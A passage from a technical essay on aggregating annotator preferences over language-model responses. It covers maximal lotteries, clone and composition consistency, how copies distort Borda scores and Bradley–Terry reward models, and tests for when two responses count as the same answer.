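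- Against a member z of B, the responses outside B contribute exactly what they contribute against *b* in the reduced agenda. The members of B add their own total probability times the margin of *r* against z. So M(p,z) = M(p′,b) + p′(b) · M(r,z), and neither term is negative.

The combined lottery is therefore maximal. It remains to show that every maximal lottery for the full agenda has this form.

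Let *p* be maximal for the full agenda, let P be the total probability it gives to B, and let *p′* be the lottery that moves all of P to *b*. If P is positive, let *r* be *p* restricted to B and rescaled to sum to one. Against any response outside B, *p′* does as well as *p*. Against *b*, *p′* does as well as *p* does against *r*, because *r* ties with itself. So *p′* is maximal.

*p′* also ties with itself. Its margin against itself is an average of its margins against the responses to which it gives positive probability. None of these margins is negative, so all of them are zero, including M(p′,b). The equation for M(p,z) then gives P · M(r,z) ≥ 0 for every z in B, so *r* is maximal for the component if P is positive. If P is zero, the division inside B has no effect, and we can choose any maximal *r*.

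The proof requires only that opposite entries of the matrix sum to zero and that all members of B have the same entry against any given response outside B. It therefore also works for the direction-only lottery and the version with cubed margins, so passing the test does not show which matrix someone used.

Software can still fail the test if it returns only one of several maximal lotteries. Suppose annotators split evenly between *a* and *b*. Rivest and Shen propose choosing the lottery that minimises the sum of squared probabilities, which gives each response 1/2. If a developer adds an exact copy of *b* that ties with it, all three responses tie and the same rule gives each 1/3. The copy has lowered the probability of *a*, although the set of maximal lotteries still satisfies the axiom. An analyst can avoid this by breaking ties first on the reduced agenda and then inside each component.

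A copy that is worse than the original is similarly harmless. Khalaf and colleagues prove that their robust lotteries, which extend maximal lotteries to a set of possible margin matrices, do not change when someone adds a model that matches an existing one or does worse, such as an old checkpoint of the same model. For an ordinary maximal lottery, this holds because a lottery that does not lose to the original response can't lose to a response that does no better against any opponent.

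### The cycle with three phrasings of one answer

In the original example, the maximal lottery gives 3/5 to *a* and 1/5 each to *b* and *c*. Suppose three phrasings, *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃*, replace *a*, and every annotator ranks them next to each other. The lottery for the reduced agenda is unchanged, so the three phrasings share 3/5. Their individual shares depend on the annotators' preferences among them.

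| Preferences among the phrasings | *a₁* | *a₂* | *a₃* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a₁* beats the other two | 3/5 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Cycle with equal margins | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Cycle with margins in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1 | 9/25 | 3/25 | 3/25 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| All three tie | any division of 3/5 | | | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The second row can mislead a reader who sees only the output. Five texts with equal probabilities look like five equally supported alternatives, but three of them give the same advice. Adding up the probabilities by answer recovers the 3/5.

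That row is also easy to verify directly. Five annotators can produce a cycle in which *a₁* beats *a₂*, *a₂* beats *a₃* and *a₃* beats *a₁*, each by three votes to two. The equal lottery then gives these vote margins:

- Against *a₁*: -1/5 from *a₂*, 1/5 from *a₃*, -1/5 from *b* and 1/5 from *c*, which sum to zero. The other two phrasings give the same total.
- Against *b*: 1/5 from each phrasing and -3/5 from *c*, which sum to zero.
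- Against *c*: -1/5 from each phrasing and 3/5 from *b*, which sum to zero.

The tie in the last row of the table can occur only if some annotators are indifferent or their number is even, since five strict verdicts on a pair can't tie. When phrasings tie, a solver may put the whole 3/5 on one of them only because the analyst listed it first.

The formula also applies to the agenda with ten wordings of *b*. If the ten form a component, they share a probability of 1/5, while *a* keeps 3/5 and *c* keeps 1/5. The problem with twelve unknown probabilities splits into one with three and one with ten. Of the 21 pairs that involve *a* or *c*, 18 only repeat the comparisons of *a* and *c* with *b* for the other nine wordings.

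The same formula explains the earlier case where three wordings of a winning answer form a cycle, so no single text is a Condorcet winner. In the reduced agenda, the answer is the Condorcet winner and has probability 1, which its wordings share. If their margins against one another are equal, each receives 1/3.

The row-minima test would find no Condorcet winner here, although a majority prefers the answer to each of its rivals. The lack of a Condorcet winner among sampled texts is therefore weak evidence of disagreement about the answer. Before reporting that preferences are cyclic, an analyst should check whether all the responses with positive probability belong to one component.

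### What copies do to Borda scores

Borda's rule can change its winner when someone adds a copy that nobody ranks first. Suppose 60 annotators prefer *a* to *b* and 40 prefer *b* to *a*. Under the points version of the rule, a response earns one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response, so *a* wins by 60 points to 40. Now add *b′*, a copy that all 100 annotators rank immediately below *b*. Each annotator gives *b* an extra point, but only the 60 who prefer *a* to *b* give *a* one, so *b* now wins by 140 points to 120.

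| | 60 annotators | 40 annotators | Points | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | first | third | 120 | 1 |
| *b* | second | first | 140 | 0 |
| *b′* | third | second | 40 | 0 |

Response *b* now wins, although no annotator has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. It gained 100 points for beating its own copy, while *a* gained only 60 against that copy. The maximal lottery still puts all its probability on *a*, which beats both other responses by 60 votes to 40.

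More copies make the effect stronger. If a share s of annotators prefers *b* to *a*, and everyone ranks k copies below *b*, then *b* wins (s + k)/(k + 1) of its comparisons on average and *a* wins 1 - s. So *b* has the higher score whenever s is greater than 1/(k + 2). One copy is enough if more than a third of annotators prefer *b*, and eight copies are enough if more than a tenth do.

Annotators are unlikely to prefer one wording of the same advice over another unanimously. But copies affect Borda scores even when annotators have no preference among them, because adding copies changes the mix of responses that each response is compared with. In the original cycle, the scores of *a*, *b* and *c* were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. With ten tied wordings of *b*, counting each tie as half a win, the scores become about 0.58, 0.52 and 0.24. Response *a* gains because ten of its eleven comparisons are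 now with *b*, which it beats. Each wording of *b* is compared mostly with the other wordings, and those ties pull its score toward 0.50.

Here the copies hurt the response they copy. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) calls Borda's rule "clone-positive", meaning that clones improve a candidate's chances, and calls counting first places "clone-negative". The "clone-positive" label fits copies that voters rank below the original, but it is a poor guide to copies that voters like as much as the original.

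Copies can even decide a contest between two unrelated candidates. Tideman gives a profile of 48 voters with five candidates, which makes a good test case for software:

- 9 voters rank *v*, *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*.
- 8 voters rank *w*, *v*, *x*, *z*, *y*.
- 15 voters rank *x*, *z*, *y*, *w*, *v*.
- 16 voters rank *y*, *z*, *v*, *w*, *x*.

The candidates *v* and *w* are clones, and so are *y* and *z*. Borda's rule selects *y*, but it selects *x* if *w* withdraws. The maximal lottery gives 1/3 to *v*, 7/24 to *x* and 3/8 to *y*, and these probabilities are the same with or without *w*.

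### Why reward models are sensitive to copies

Developers often train a language model by first fitting a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that a response with reward r(y) beats one with reward r(z) with probability

σ(r(y) - r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the annotators' verdicts most probable. Conitzer and colleagues raised the problem of clones for this kind of training in 2024, noting that chatbot responses may often be very similar and that some standard training methods implicitly use Borda's rule, which "badly violates" independence of clones.

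Halpern and colleagues give the theorem behind this connection. It assumes that the developer knows the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair, and that each response can have any reward, independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the fitted rewards put the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The proof has two steps:

1. At the best fit, a small change to r(y) can't improve the predictions. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero shows that the predicted win rate of y, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual average win rate. The actual average is its Borda score.
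2. Against any fixed opponent, a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate. A response with a higher reward than another therefore has a higher average, and so a higher Borda score.

According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo found the equality in the first step before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for language models.

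For the 100 annotators who compare *a* and *b*, the fitted reward of *a* is initially 0.41 higher than that of *b*, which matches the true majority of 60%. After *b′* is added, the reward of *b* is about 0.31 higher than that of *a*, and the reward of *b′* is about 1.24 lower than that of *a*. The model now predicts that 58% of annotators prefer *b* to *a*, although only 40% do. A single reward per response cannot match all three majorities, and the fit reverses the majority between *a* and *b* to account for the unanimous preference between the copies.

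The next stage of training can magnify the error. Developers usually shift the language model towards high-reward responses while penalising it for moving far from its original probabilities. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β sets how strong the shift is. If the original model gives each of the two answers probability 1/2, and splits the second answer's probability equally between its copies when there are two, then with β = 5 the trained model gives *a* a probability of 88% without the copy and 30% with it.

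A real reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so it tends to give almost identical texts similar rewards. That makes a large gap between *b* and *b′* unlikely, but adding copies still changes the mix of opponents, which can affect the rewards. In the example with ten tied wordings, all ten have the same Borda score and would receive the same reward even without shared parameters. The fitted rewards still put *a* ahead of *b*, although they put *b* ahead when each answer had only one wording.

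Opponents also count in proportion to how often they appear in the comparisons. The Borda score in the theorem is the chance of beating an opponent drawn from the same distribution as the candidates. If the developer samples candidates from a language model, answers that the model frequently produces carry more weight as opponents, even if every text is unique.

Reducing each pair to a majority label before fitting does not stop copies from changing the result. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the three-response cycle, each response wins one contest, but with ten wordings of *b*, response *a* wins ten and *c* still wins one.

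### Random dictatorship and the division inside a component

Random dictatorship satisfies cloning consistency. Changing the number of copies in a component doesn't move the drawn annotator's favourite into or out of it, and a favourite outside the component stays the same response. Each response outside the component therefore keeps its probability.

The division inside is another matter. Brandl and colleagues point out that random dictatorship violates composition consistency, which a profile of six annotators can show:

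- Three rank *a*, *b*, *b′*.
- One ranks *b*, *b′*, *a*.
- Two rank *b′*, *b*, *a*.

The two copies form a component, and four of the six annotators prefer *b* to *b′*. If these two were the only responses, random dictatorship would give *b* 2/3 and *b′* 1/3. In the reduced agenda, *a* and *b* each receive 1/2. Composition consistency therefore requires 1/2 for *a*, 1/3 for *b* and 1/6 for *b′*. Random dictatorship instead gives *b* 1/6 and *b′* 1/3, because the three annotators who rank *a* first don't influence the choice between the copies.

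This result is defensible because the people who want the advice in *b* arguably have the best claim to choose its wording, and two of those three prefer *b′*. Composition consistency gives the annotators who oppose the advice an equal say. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of voters want to eat at a Chinese restaurant, whose two floors count as separate options. They split evenly between the floors, so the 48% who would rather eat at an Indian restaurant decide which floor wins.

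For text, this could mean that people who dislike a piece of advice choose its least persuasive version. They cannot lower the advice's total probability, which the reduced agenda determines, but they can make the answer worse for the people who wanted that advice.

### When the choice of wording matters

Brandl and Brandt argue that a rule should take account of preferences between clones, since clones compare in the same way with every other alternative but are not identical to one another. If two thirds of voters prefer *b* to *b′*, Brandl and Brandt expect the rule to give *b* the higher probability. This is persuasive when one version of a response is clearer or kinder than another, because someone has to choose which version users read, and a majority of annotators is a reasonable guide.

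Halpern and colleagues are more sceptical. They think comparisons within a cluster of near-identical texts add little information, because any preferences are minor, idiosyncratic and usually unrelated to the quality that developers want to measure. But a maximal lottery can turn a trivial preference into a large difference in probability. If 51% prefer *a₁* to each of the other phrasings in the cycle, *a₁* receives the entire 3/5. With 100 judgements per pair, sampling error could easily produce that majority.

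The cost of ignoring these preferences is possible to calculate. Suppose a developer computes the maximal lottery between answers and then divides each answer's probability equally among its wordings. The resulting lottery still doesn't lose to any response outside the component. Its largest loss to a wording inside is

P · M(z,r),

where P is the component's total probability, *r* is the equal division, and z is the wording that does best against *r*. If a component has two wordings and probability 1/5, and two thirds of annotators prefer the first, this loss is 1/5 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/30. The lottery then wins 48.3% of comparisons with the preferred wording instead of 50%. If the majority for the first wording is only 51%, the win rate is 49.9%.

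When variants differ only in wording and the majorities between them are narrow, a developer loses almost nothing by dividing the probability equally among them. This keeps some variety in phrasing and leaves annotators more time to compare different answers. A large majority for one wording is a reason to measure the preference properly and use the composition formula, and also to reread the texts, since they often differ in more than wording in such cases.

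## Why these axioms together leave only maximal lotteries

A developer running an annotation project chooses how to batch the annotators and how many versions of each answer to sample. Population consistency and composition consistency limit how batching and extra versions, respectively, can affect the result. Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule that simply names winners can satisfy both axioms, and that among rules that return lotteries, only maximal lotteries do.

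### Borda, Condorcet and the impossibility

The conflict between the axioms goes back to a dispute in 18th-century France. Jean-Charles de Borda wanted to score candidates by their positions in the voters' rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out that a candidate can lose under such scoring even if a majority prefers them to each of the other candidates.

In the 1970s, John Smith and Peyton Young showed that population consistency is the defining property of scoring rules. These rules award points for each position in a ranking, and they include Borda's rule and counting first places. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, note that every scoring rule violates Condorcet's principle. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), they also proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule that names winners satisfies the strong form of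 population consistency. Brandl and colleagues observe that the same proof covers the weaker form. According to Brandl and Brandt, the conflict already arises with three alternatives and at most nine voters.

Jean-François Laslier proved in 1996 that no scoring rule that respects unanimous preferences satisfies composition consistency. Several Condorcet-consistent rules do satisfy it, including the essential set, which is the set of all responses with positive probability in some maximal lottery.

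The impossibility theorem of Brandl and colleagues covers set-valued rules, which return one or more winners without probabilities. No such rule can satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency while meeting a few background conditions. The most important condition is decisiveness, which requires ties to be rare. Without it, a rule could satisfy both axioms by excluding a response only when all annotators prefer the same alternative to it, but on most agendas that would exclude very few responses.

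The proof uses three responses, x, y and z, and six profiles in which both x and y must win:

- In a balanced cycle, a third of the annotators rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x, and a third rank z, x, y. Nothing distinguishes the responses, so all three win.
- In three further profiles, half the annotators hold one ranking and the other half hold its exact reverse. Again all three responses win.
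- In the fifth profile, half rank x, y, z and half rank y, z, x. Everyone places y directly above z, so z loses, while x and y tie.
- In the sixth, half rank y, x, z and half rank x, z, y. Everyone places x directly above z, so again z loses, and x and y tie.

Population consistency requires x and y to both win in every mixture of these six profiles. The profiles differ enough that their mixtures fill a solid region in the space of all profiles. Inside that region, no small change in the annotators' preferences can break the tie, which contradicts decisiveness.

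Mixing the six profiles in equal parts gives 36 annotators, of whom 19 prefer x to y and 20 prefer x to z, so a maximal lottery selects x alone. It avoids the contradiction because it must give each response probability 1/3 in the balanced cycle. A set-valued rule can only declare a three-way tie there, which puts x and y among the winners. The equal lottery is not acceptable in the fifth and sixth profiles, where z must have zero probability, so the six profiles share no lottery that population consistency could carry over to the mixture.

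Young and Levenglick avoided the conflict between consistency and Condorcet's principle in a different way, with a rule that returns rankings instead of winners. Only Kemeny's rule satisfies their versions of these two axioms together with two basic conditions. It selects the ranking that disagrees least often with the voters' pairwise preferences. This does not help a developer who needs one response, because keeping only the top of Kemeny's ranking gives a Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners, and such rules violate population consistency.

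### The theorem and its background conditions

In the characterization theorem, a rule assigns a non-empty set of accepted lotteries to every profile on every finite agenda. The profile contains only the share of annotators who hold each strict ranking, so the result cannot depend on who the annotators are or how many took part. The rule must also meet four conditions:

- Continuity: if a sequence of profiles on one agenda approaches a limit, and lotteries accepted along the way approach *p*, the rule accepts *p* at the limit.
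- Convexity: if the rule accepts two lotteries, it accepts every mixture of them.
- Unanimity: if there are two responses and everyone prefers x, the rule gives x probability 1.
- Decisiveness: arbitrarily close to any profile with several accepted lotteries, there is a profile with exactly one.

A rule of this kind satisfies population consistency and composition consistency if and only if it accepts exactly the maximal lotteries.

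Condorcet consistency follows from the axioms, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately. Neutrality, the equal treatment of responses, also follows. Suppose a new text y takes the place of x in every annotator's ranking. If we first insert y next to x as a copy, the two together receive the probability x had. If we then remove x, y receives all of that probability. A response's probability therefore depends only on its place in the rankings.

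### How the proof works

With two responses, population consistency allows many rules, including majority rule and random dictatorship. Composition consistency rules out all of these except majority rule, which can be shown by adding a third response. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a short, a medium and a long answer in that order, and 40% rank them in reverse. The short and medium answers form a component, and so do the medium and long ones. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so let λ be the probability that the rule gives to the more popular response in any pair.

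Treating the medium and long answers as one component gives the short answer probability λ. Treating the short and medium answers as one component gives that component λ, and the short answer gets a fraction λ of that, or λ². A rule that returns a single lottery must therefore satisfy λ = λ², so λ is 0 or 1. The other conditions exclude 0, because it would favour the minority. Random dictatorship sets λ to 0.6, so it would have to give the short answer both 0.6 and 0.36. If a rule returns several lotteries, repeating the argument shows that it must return every possible lottery, which the other conditions allow only at an exact tie.

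Brandl and colleagues then consider profiles close to the uniform one, in which every possible ranking has equal support. They split any such profile that has a Condorcet winner into simpler profiles that contain components, and use the result for smaller agendas to show that the rule must accept that winner.

The central step shows that the rule can accept only maximal lotteries. In the question about the manager, random dictatorship gave *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and this lottery lost to *a* by a fifth of a vote. Suppose a rule satisfies both axioms but accepts this lottery.

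1. Replace *a* with two tied copies and *b* with two tied copies. By composition consistency, the rule accepts the lottery that gives each of the five texts 1/5.
2. Pick one copy of *a*, and average the profile over every way of exchanging the other four texts. By neutrality and population consistency, the rule still accepts the equal lottery. The chosen copy beat the other four texts by one vote in total, so it now beats each of them by a quarter of a vote. It has become a Condorcet winner.
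3. Dilute this profile with the uniform one, where the rule accepts every lottery. By population consistency, it still accepts the equal lottery. But the diluted profile is almost uniform, so the rule must also accept the lottery that always selects the chosen copy.

The rule now returns two very different lotteries at a profile with a clear winner. The rest of the proof shows that it also returns more than one lottery across a whole region of profiles, which contradicts decisiveness.

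It remains to show that the rule accepts every maximal lottery when there are several. Brandl and colleagues approach the profile through a sequence of others, each with only one maximal lottery. The rule must return at least one lottery for each of these profiles, and the maximal lottery is the only one it can return. Continuity extends the result to the original profile, and convexity adds the mixtures.

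### The second characterization

Brandl and colleagues also give a version of the theorem that replaces composition consistency with cloning consistency and Condorcet consistency, and Brandl's thesis covers both versions. The second may appeal to a developer who doesn't want copies of one answer to affect the probabilities of other answers, but sees no reason to let every annotator influence the choice of wording. However, it leads to the same rule, which divides probability within a component in the same way. If one wording beats its own variants and all other responses, Condorcet consistency gives it probability 1. Dividing the answer's probability equally among its wordings would therefore violate Condorcet consistency.

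None of the axioms is redundant. The rules in this table all meet the background conditions.

| Rule | Population | Cloning | Composition | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Random dictatorship | yes | yes | no | no |
| Maximal lotteries with cubed margins | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cubed margins for three responses, ordinary margins otherwise | yes | no | no | yes |

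In the first characterization, random dictatorship fails only composition consistency, and the version with cubed margins fails only population consistency. In the second, random dictatorship fails only Condorcet consistency, the cubed version fails only population consistency, and the hybrid in the last row fails only cloning consistency. The hybrid is artificial, but random dictatorship is a serious alternative to maximal lotteries.

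The cubed version needs four responses to fail. Suppose that in two equally large groups, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each with a margin of 0.1. The groups differ in how these responses compare with a fourth, *d*:

| | *a* over *d* | *b* over *d* | *c* over *d* | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.3 | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.011 |
| Second group | -0.2 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 0.011 |
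| Both groups | 0.05 | 0.05 | -0.2 | -0.008 |

With cubed margins, the lottery that gives *a*, *b* and *c* equal chances beats *d* in each group, and it is the only lottery the rule accepts in either. When the groups merge, it loses to *d*, so the rule no longer accepts it. With ordinary margins, it loses to *d* in both groups by a third of 0.1, so the axiom doesn't require the rule to accept it when they merge.

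The direction-only version fails continuity as well as population consistency. In a cycle of three, it gives each response probability 1/3, however narrow the majorities are. If the lead of *a* over *b* shrinks to an exact tie, the probability of *c* must jump from 1/3 to zero.

Most of the background conditions are also necessary. Without unanimity, a rule could reverse every ranking and return the maximal lotteries of the result. Without decisiveness, it could return every lottery that gives zero probability to responses that all annotators rank below the same alternative. Without continuity, when several lotteries are maximal, it could leave out the extreme ones, such as those that give all the probability to one of two tied responses.

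### What the 2026 note changes

The original theorem works with shares of annotators, and two of its conditions refer to arbitrarily small changes in those shares. Five annotators can't produce such changes, since each of them is a fifth of the profile. Brandl and Brandt therefore restate the theorem for finite numbers of voters, with conditions about adding people:

- Homogeneity: replacing every annotator with the same number of identical annotators changes nothing. The original framework had this built in.
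- Continuity: suppose a fixed group joins a main group, and the rule returns only *p* however many times the main group is replicated. Then the main group alone must accept *p*.
- Resolvability: if the rule accepts several lotteries, one additional annotator with a suitable ranking can reduce them to one. For maximal lotteries, any ranking will do.
- Faithfulness: if a single annotator prefers x to y, the rule does not return only the lottery that always selects y.

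This form of continuity is weaker than the original, so the theorem excludes more rules. The note also allows irrational probabilities, and it proves the impossibility for set-valued rules with cloning consistency alone. The second characterization needs only a weak form of Condorcet consistency, under which the rule must accept any response that loses to no other. However, it also requires that rational probabilities determine each set of accepted lotteries.

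Brandl and Brandt also show that convexity is necessary in their framework, because a rule that accepts only the maximal lotteries with fractional probabilities satisfies all the other axioms. They leave open whether homogeneity is necessary.

The theorem also assumes an infinite supply of possible alternatives, even though each agenda is finite, so that the proof can create as many copies as it needs. Brandl and Brandt report that for any finite supply of five or more alternatives, some other rule satisfies both axioms and on some profiles also accepts lotteries that are not maximal. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so the exact theorem does not strictly apply to it. This probably matters little in practice, because Brandl and Brandt add that the accepted lotteries must still be approximately maximal.

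### What the theorem supports for text

The theorem shows that any competing rule that meets the background conditions breaks one of the axioms on some profile, but not how often such profiles occur in annotation data. When a Condorcet winner exists, the ordinary, cubed and direction-only versions all select it, as does every deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule. The choice among these rules therefore matters only for prompts without a Condorcet winner, and a developer should count those prompts before citing the theorem as a reason to prefer one of the rules.

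The theorem also needs composition consistency in cases that don't involve paraphrases. In the proof for two responses, the medium and long answers formed a component because everyone ranked them next to each other, though no reader would call them duplicates. Another step treats all the responses except one as a component. Someone may accept the axiom because ten wordings of the same advice shouldn't count ten times, but that reason doesn't cover these cases. If the axiom applied only to paraphrases, this proof would fail.

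Restricting the axiom in that way would require a rule that depends on the texts themselves, which conflicts with neutrality. Suppose a developer uses a similarity score to merge responses before the vote. Two agendas with identical rankings can then produce different lotteries because the texts in one are more similar to each other. Cloning consistency implies neutrality, so this procedure must break cloning consistency on some profile. That may be acceptable, but the developer can then cite the theorem only for the vote after merging, not for the whole procedure.

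Near-duplicates expose a larger gap, because neither cloning consistency nor continuity directly covers the addition of an almost identical response. Cloning consistency compares agendas of different sizes, but it requires an exact component. Continuity allows small changes in preferences, but only over a fixed agenda. An analyst can combine them by first adding an exact copy and then changing a few rankings, but continuity does not specify how small that change must be. Continuity also measures closeness by annotators' rankings rather than by wording, and inserting "not" into a sentence may change everyone's ranking while barely changing the text.

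The axioms in the theorem allow a new response that isn't a copy to greatly change the probabilities of existing responses. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer A to B, so B has zero probability. Adding a third alternative, C, that beats A and loses to B raises B's probability to 1/3.

Maximal lotteries do satisfy a separate condition on changing agendas, which Brandl and colleagues call agenda-consistency. It implies that removing responses with zero probability leaves a maximal lottery maximal. If a response is added, the existing lottery stays maximal if and only if it doesn't lose to that response on average. An analyst can check this by comparing the new response, near-duplicate or not, only with those that already have positive probability.

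## How to decide when two responses count as the same alternative

Cloning consistency and composition consistency apply only to exact components, and two different texts rarely form an exact component. If two responses are identical character for character, a developer can often merge them beforehand, as Halpern and colleagues note. For every other pair, the developer needs a test to decide whether the responses count as the same alternative. Some tests use the annotators' rankings and others use the texts, and the two kinds often give different results.

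### Tests that use the rankings

The strictest test is the definition of a component, which requires every annotator to rank the two responses next to each other. The test needs a full ranking from every annotator, and the pair fails if even one annotator ranks another response between them.

The next test is whether responses x and y have equal margins, M(x,z) = M(y,z), against every other response z. This is enough for maximal lotteries and requires only pairwise judgments. But if x and y pass only because annotators with opposite rankings cancel each other out, the margins will no longer be equal once the project recruits more annotators from one side than the other.

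Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, defines two measures for pairs that almost pass the first test:

- Two responses are α-deletion clones if at most a share α of annotators rank something between them. Removing those annotators would leave an exact pair of clones.
- They are β-swap clones if it takes at most β swaps of neighbouring responses per annotator, on average, to make them adjacent in every ranking. An annotator who puts three responses between them adds three swaps.

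Both measures are zero for exact clones, but otherwise they can order pairs differently. In Delemazure's example, ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine of them rank one pair of candidates next to each other, and the tenth ranks one of the pair first and the other last. The pair's α is only 0.1, but its β is 9.8 because the tenth voter ranks 98 candidates between them. For another pair, four voters each rank one candidate between the two, so α and β are both 0.4. The first pair is therefore closer than the second by α, but much farther apart by β.

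Both α and β limit how far the margins of x and y can differ. An annotator who ranks z between x and y prefers one of them to z and z to the other, so the two verdicts differ by 2. The margins of x and y against any single z therefore differ by at most 2α, and their differences against all other responses add up to at most 2β. A small α rules out a large gap against any one response, and a small β also rules out moderate gaps against many responses.

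Whether an α is low depends on the number of responses. Delemazure proves that α averages (m - 2)/m over all pairs in any profile with m candidates. An α of 0.4 is therefore close to the average of 0.5 for four responses, but far below the average of 0.83 for twelve.

Measures for pairs also mislead when an answer has more than two wordings. Suppose the ten wordings of *b*, the advice to tell the manager now, form an exact component, and each annotator orders them at random. Any two of them are adjacent only a fifth of the time, because other wordings of *b* usually lie between them. The pair's α is 0.8, although no annotator places *a* or *c* between any of the ten wordings.

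The remedy is to test the whole set and count only the outside responses ranked between its members. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) defines two relaxations of this kind. A set is an "independent clone" if at least a given number of voters rank its members with no outsiders between them. It is an "approximate clone" if every voter ranks its members with at most a given number of outsiders between them.

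### Tests that use the text

Text tests are cheaper because they need no annotators. The most common one uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The developer picks a threshold and counts two responses as the same alternative if their similarity is above it.

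Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, suggest that approximate clones could be defined by the distance between their embeddings, and give the example of replacing an adjective in a response with a synonym. They assume that responses close in text are also close in value: if two responses are a distance d apart, each annotator's rewards for them differ by at most K · d, for some constant K. Each annotator's verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, whose curve σ has a slope of at most 1/4, so the two responses' margins against any third response z differ by at most K · d/2.

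This guarantee would be convenient if K were known, but K cannot be determined from the embedding. K must also be large enough to cover the effect of inserting "not", so the bound permits large gaps even between harmless paraphrases.

A second text test checks whether two responses mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, given the question. A small language model classifies each direction as entailment, contradiction or neither, and the pair passes only if both directions are entailment. To measure how uncertain a model is about its answer without counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreement, Kuhn and colleagues calculate the entropy over groups of equivalent answers, which they call semantic entropy. When they labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the test was right 92.7% of the time on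 one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The questions in both sets have short factual answers, which are easier to compare than advice.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser criterion for open-ended prompts, counting two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two retellings of a story with the same plot but different character names count as the same. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled pairs, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 further pairs. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so at that rate the classifier would mislabel about nine.

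### Where the tests disagree

Consider three answers to a question about the end of the Thirty Years' War:

- "The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648."
- "The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1658."
- "Fighting stopped in 1648, when the Westphalian treaties were signed."

The first two responses differ by one digit, and the second is false. The first and third share few words but give the same answer. An embedding is likely to put the first two closer together than the first and third, while an entailment test should separate the first two.

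Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured both kinds of error on sets of 1,000 pairs. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the average cosine similarity between the original and the altered answer was still 0.91. Entailment models made the opposite error, giving correct answers of very different lengths an average score of 0.29 and scoring a one-word answer against the full sentence at 0.27. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct answers about mammals that fail mutual entailment because one of them adds "like humans and dogs".

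Neither entailment clustering nor embedding clustering is clearly better at matching human groupings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), both scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 on measures of agreement with those groupings, where 1 is a perfect match.

Raising the threshold does not fix the embedding test. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would merge many answers that express different ideas, and even 0.9 would merge many of the altered facts in Hoche and colleagues' experiment.

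Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to pick out the fact that answers the question, and it detected unreliable answers better than the standard tools. They built its training data on the assumption that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. That is reasonable for the date of a treaty, but "Should I tell my manager?" has several defensible answers, and the assumption would merge them into one alternative.

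Annotators' rankings may conflict with every text test. If no annotator checks the date, they may all rank the 1648 and 1658 answers next to each other, which makes the false answer an exact clone of the true one. A one-sentence and a five-paragraph version of *b* give the same advice, but an annotator who dislikes long answers may rank *c* between them.

For the axioms, whether two responses count as the same alternative depends only on the annotators' verdicts. A match in an embedding or an entailment model can help predict those verdicts, which is useful for choosing which pairs to check. A developer who wants to keep false answers out also needs a factual check, because two responses may have equal margins only because annotators missed an error in one of them.

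### Why similarity does not produce clean groups

Even a reliable test for pairs may not sort an agenda into groups. Suppose a model gives five versions of advice about the job search:

1. Tell your manager now.
2. Tell your manager once you have started applying.
3. Tell your manager once you have an interview.
4. Tell your manager once you are a finalist.
5. Tell your manager once you have a signed offer.

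Each version is close to the next, but the first is the open advice *b* and the last is the cautious advice *a*. Small differences in margin can add up in the same way. If the five versions have margins of 0.20, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 against *c*, every neighbouring pair is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the first and last differ by 0.16.

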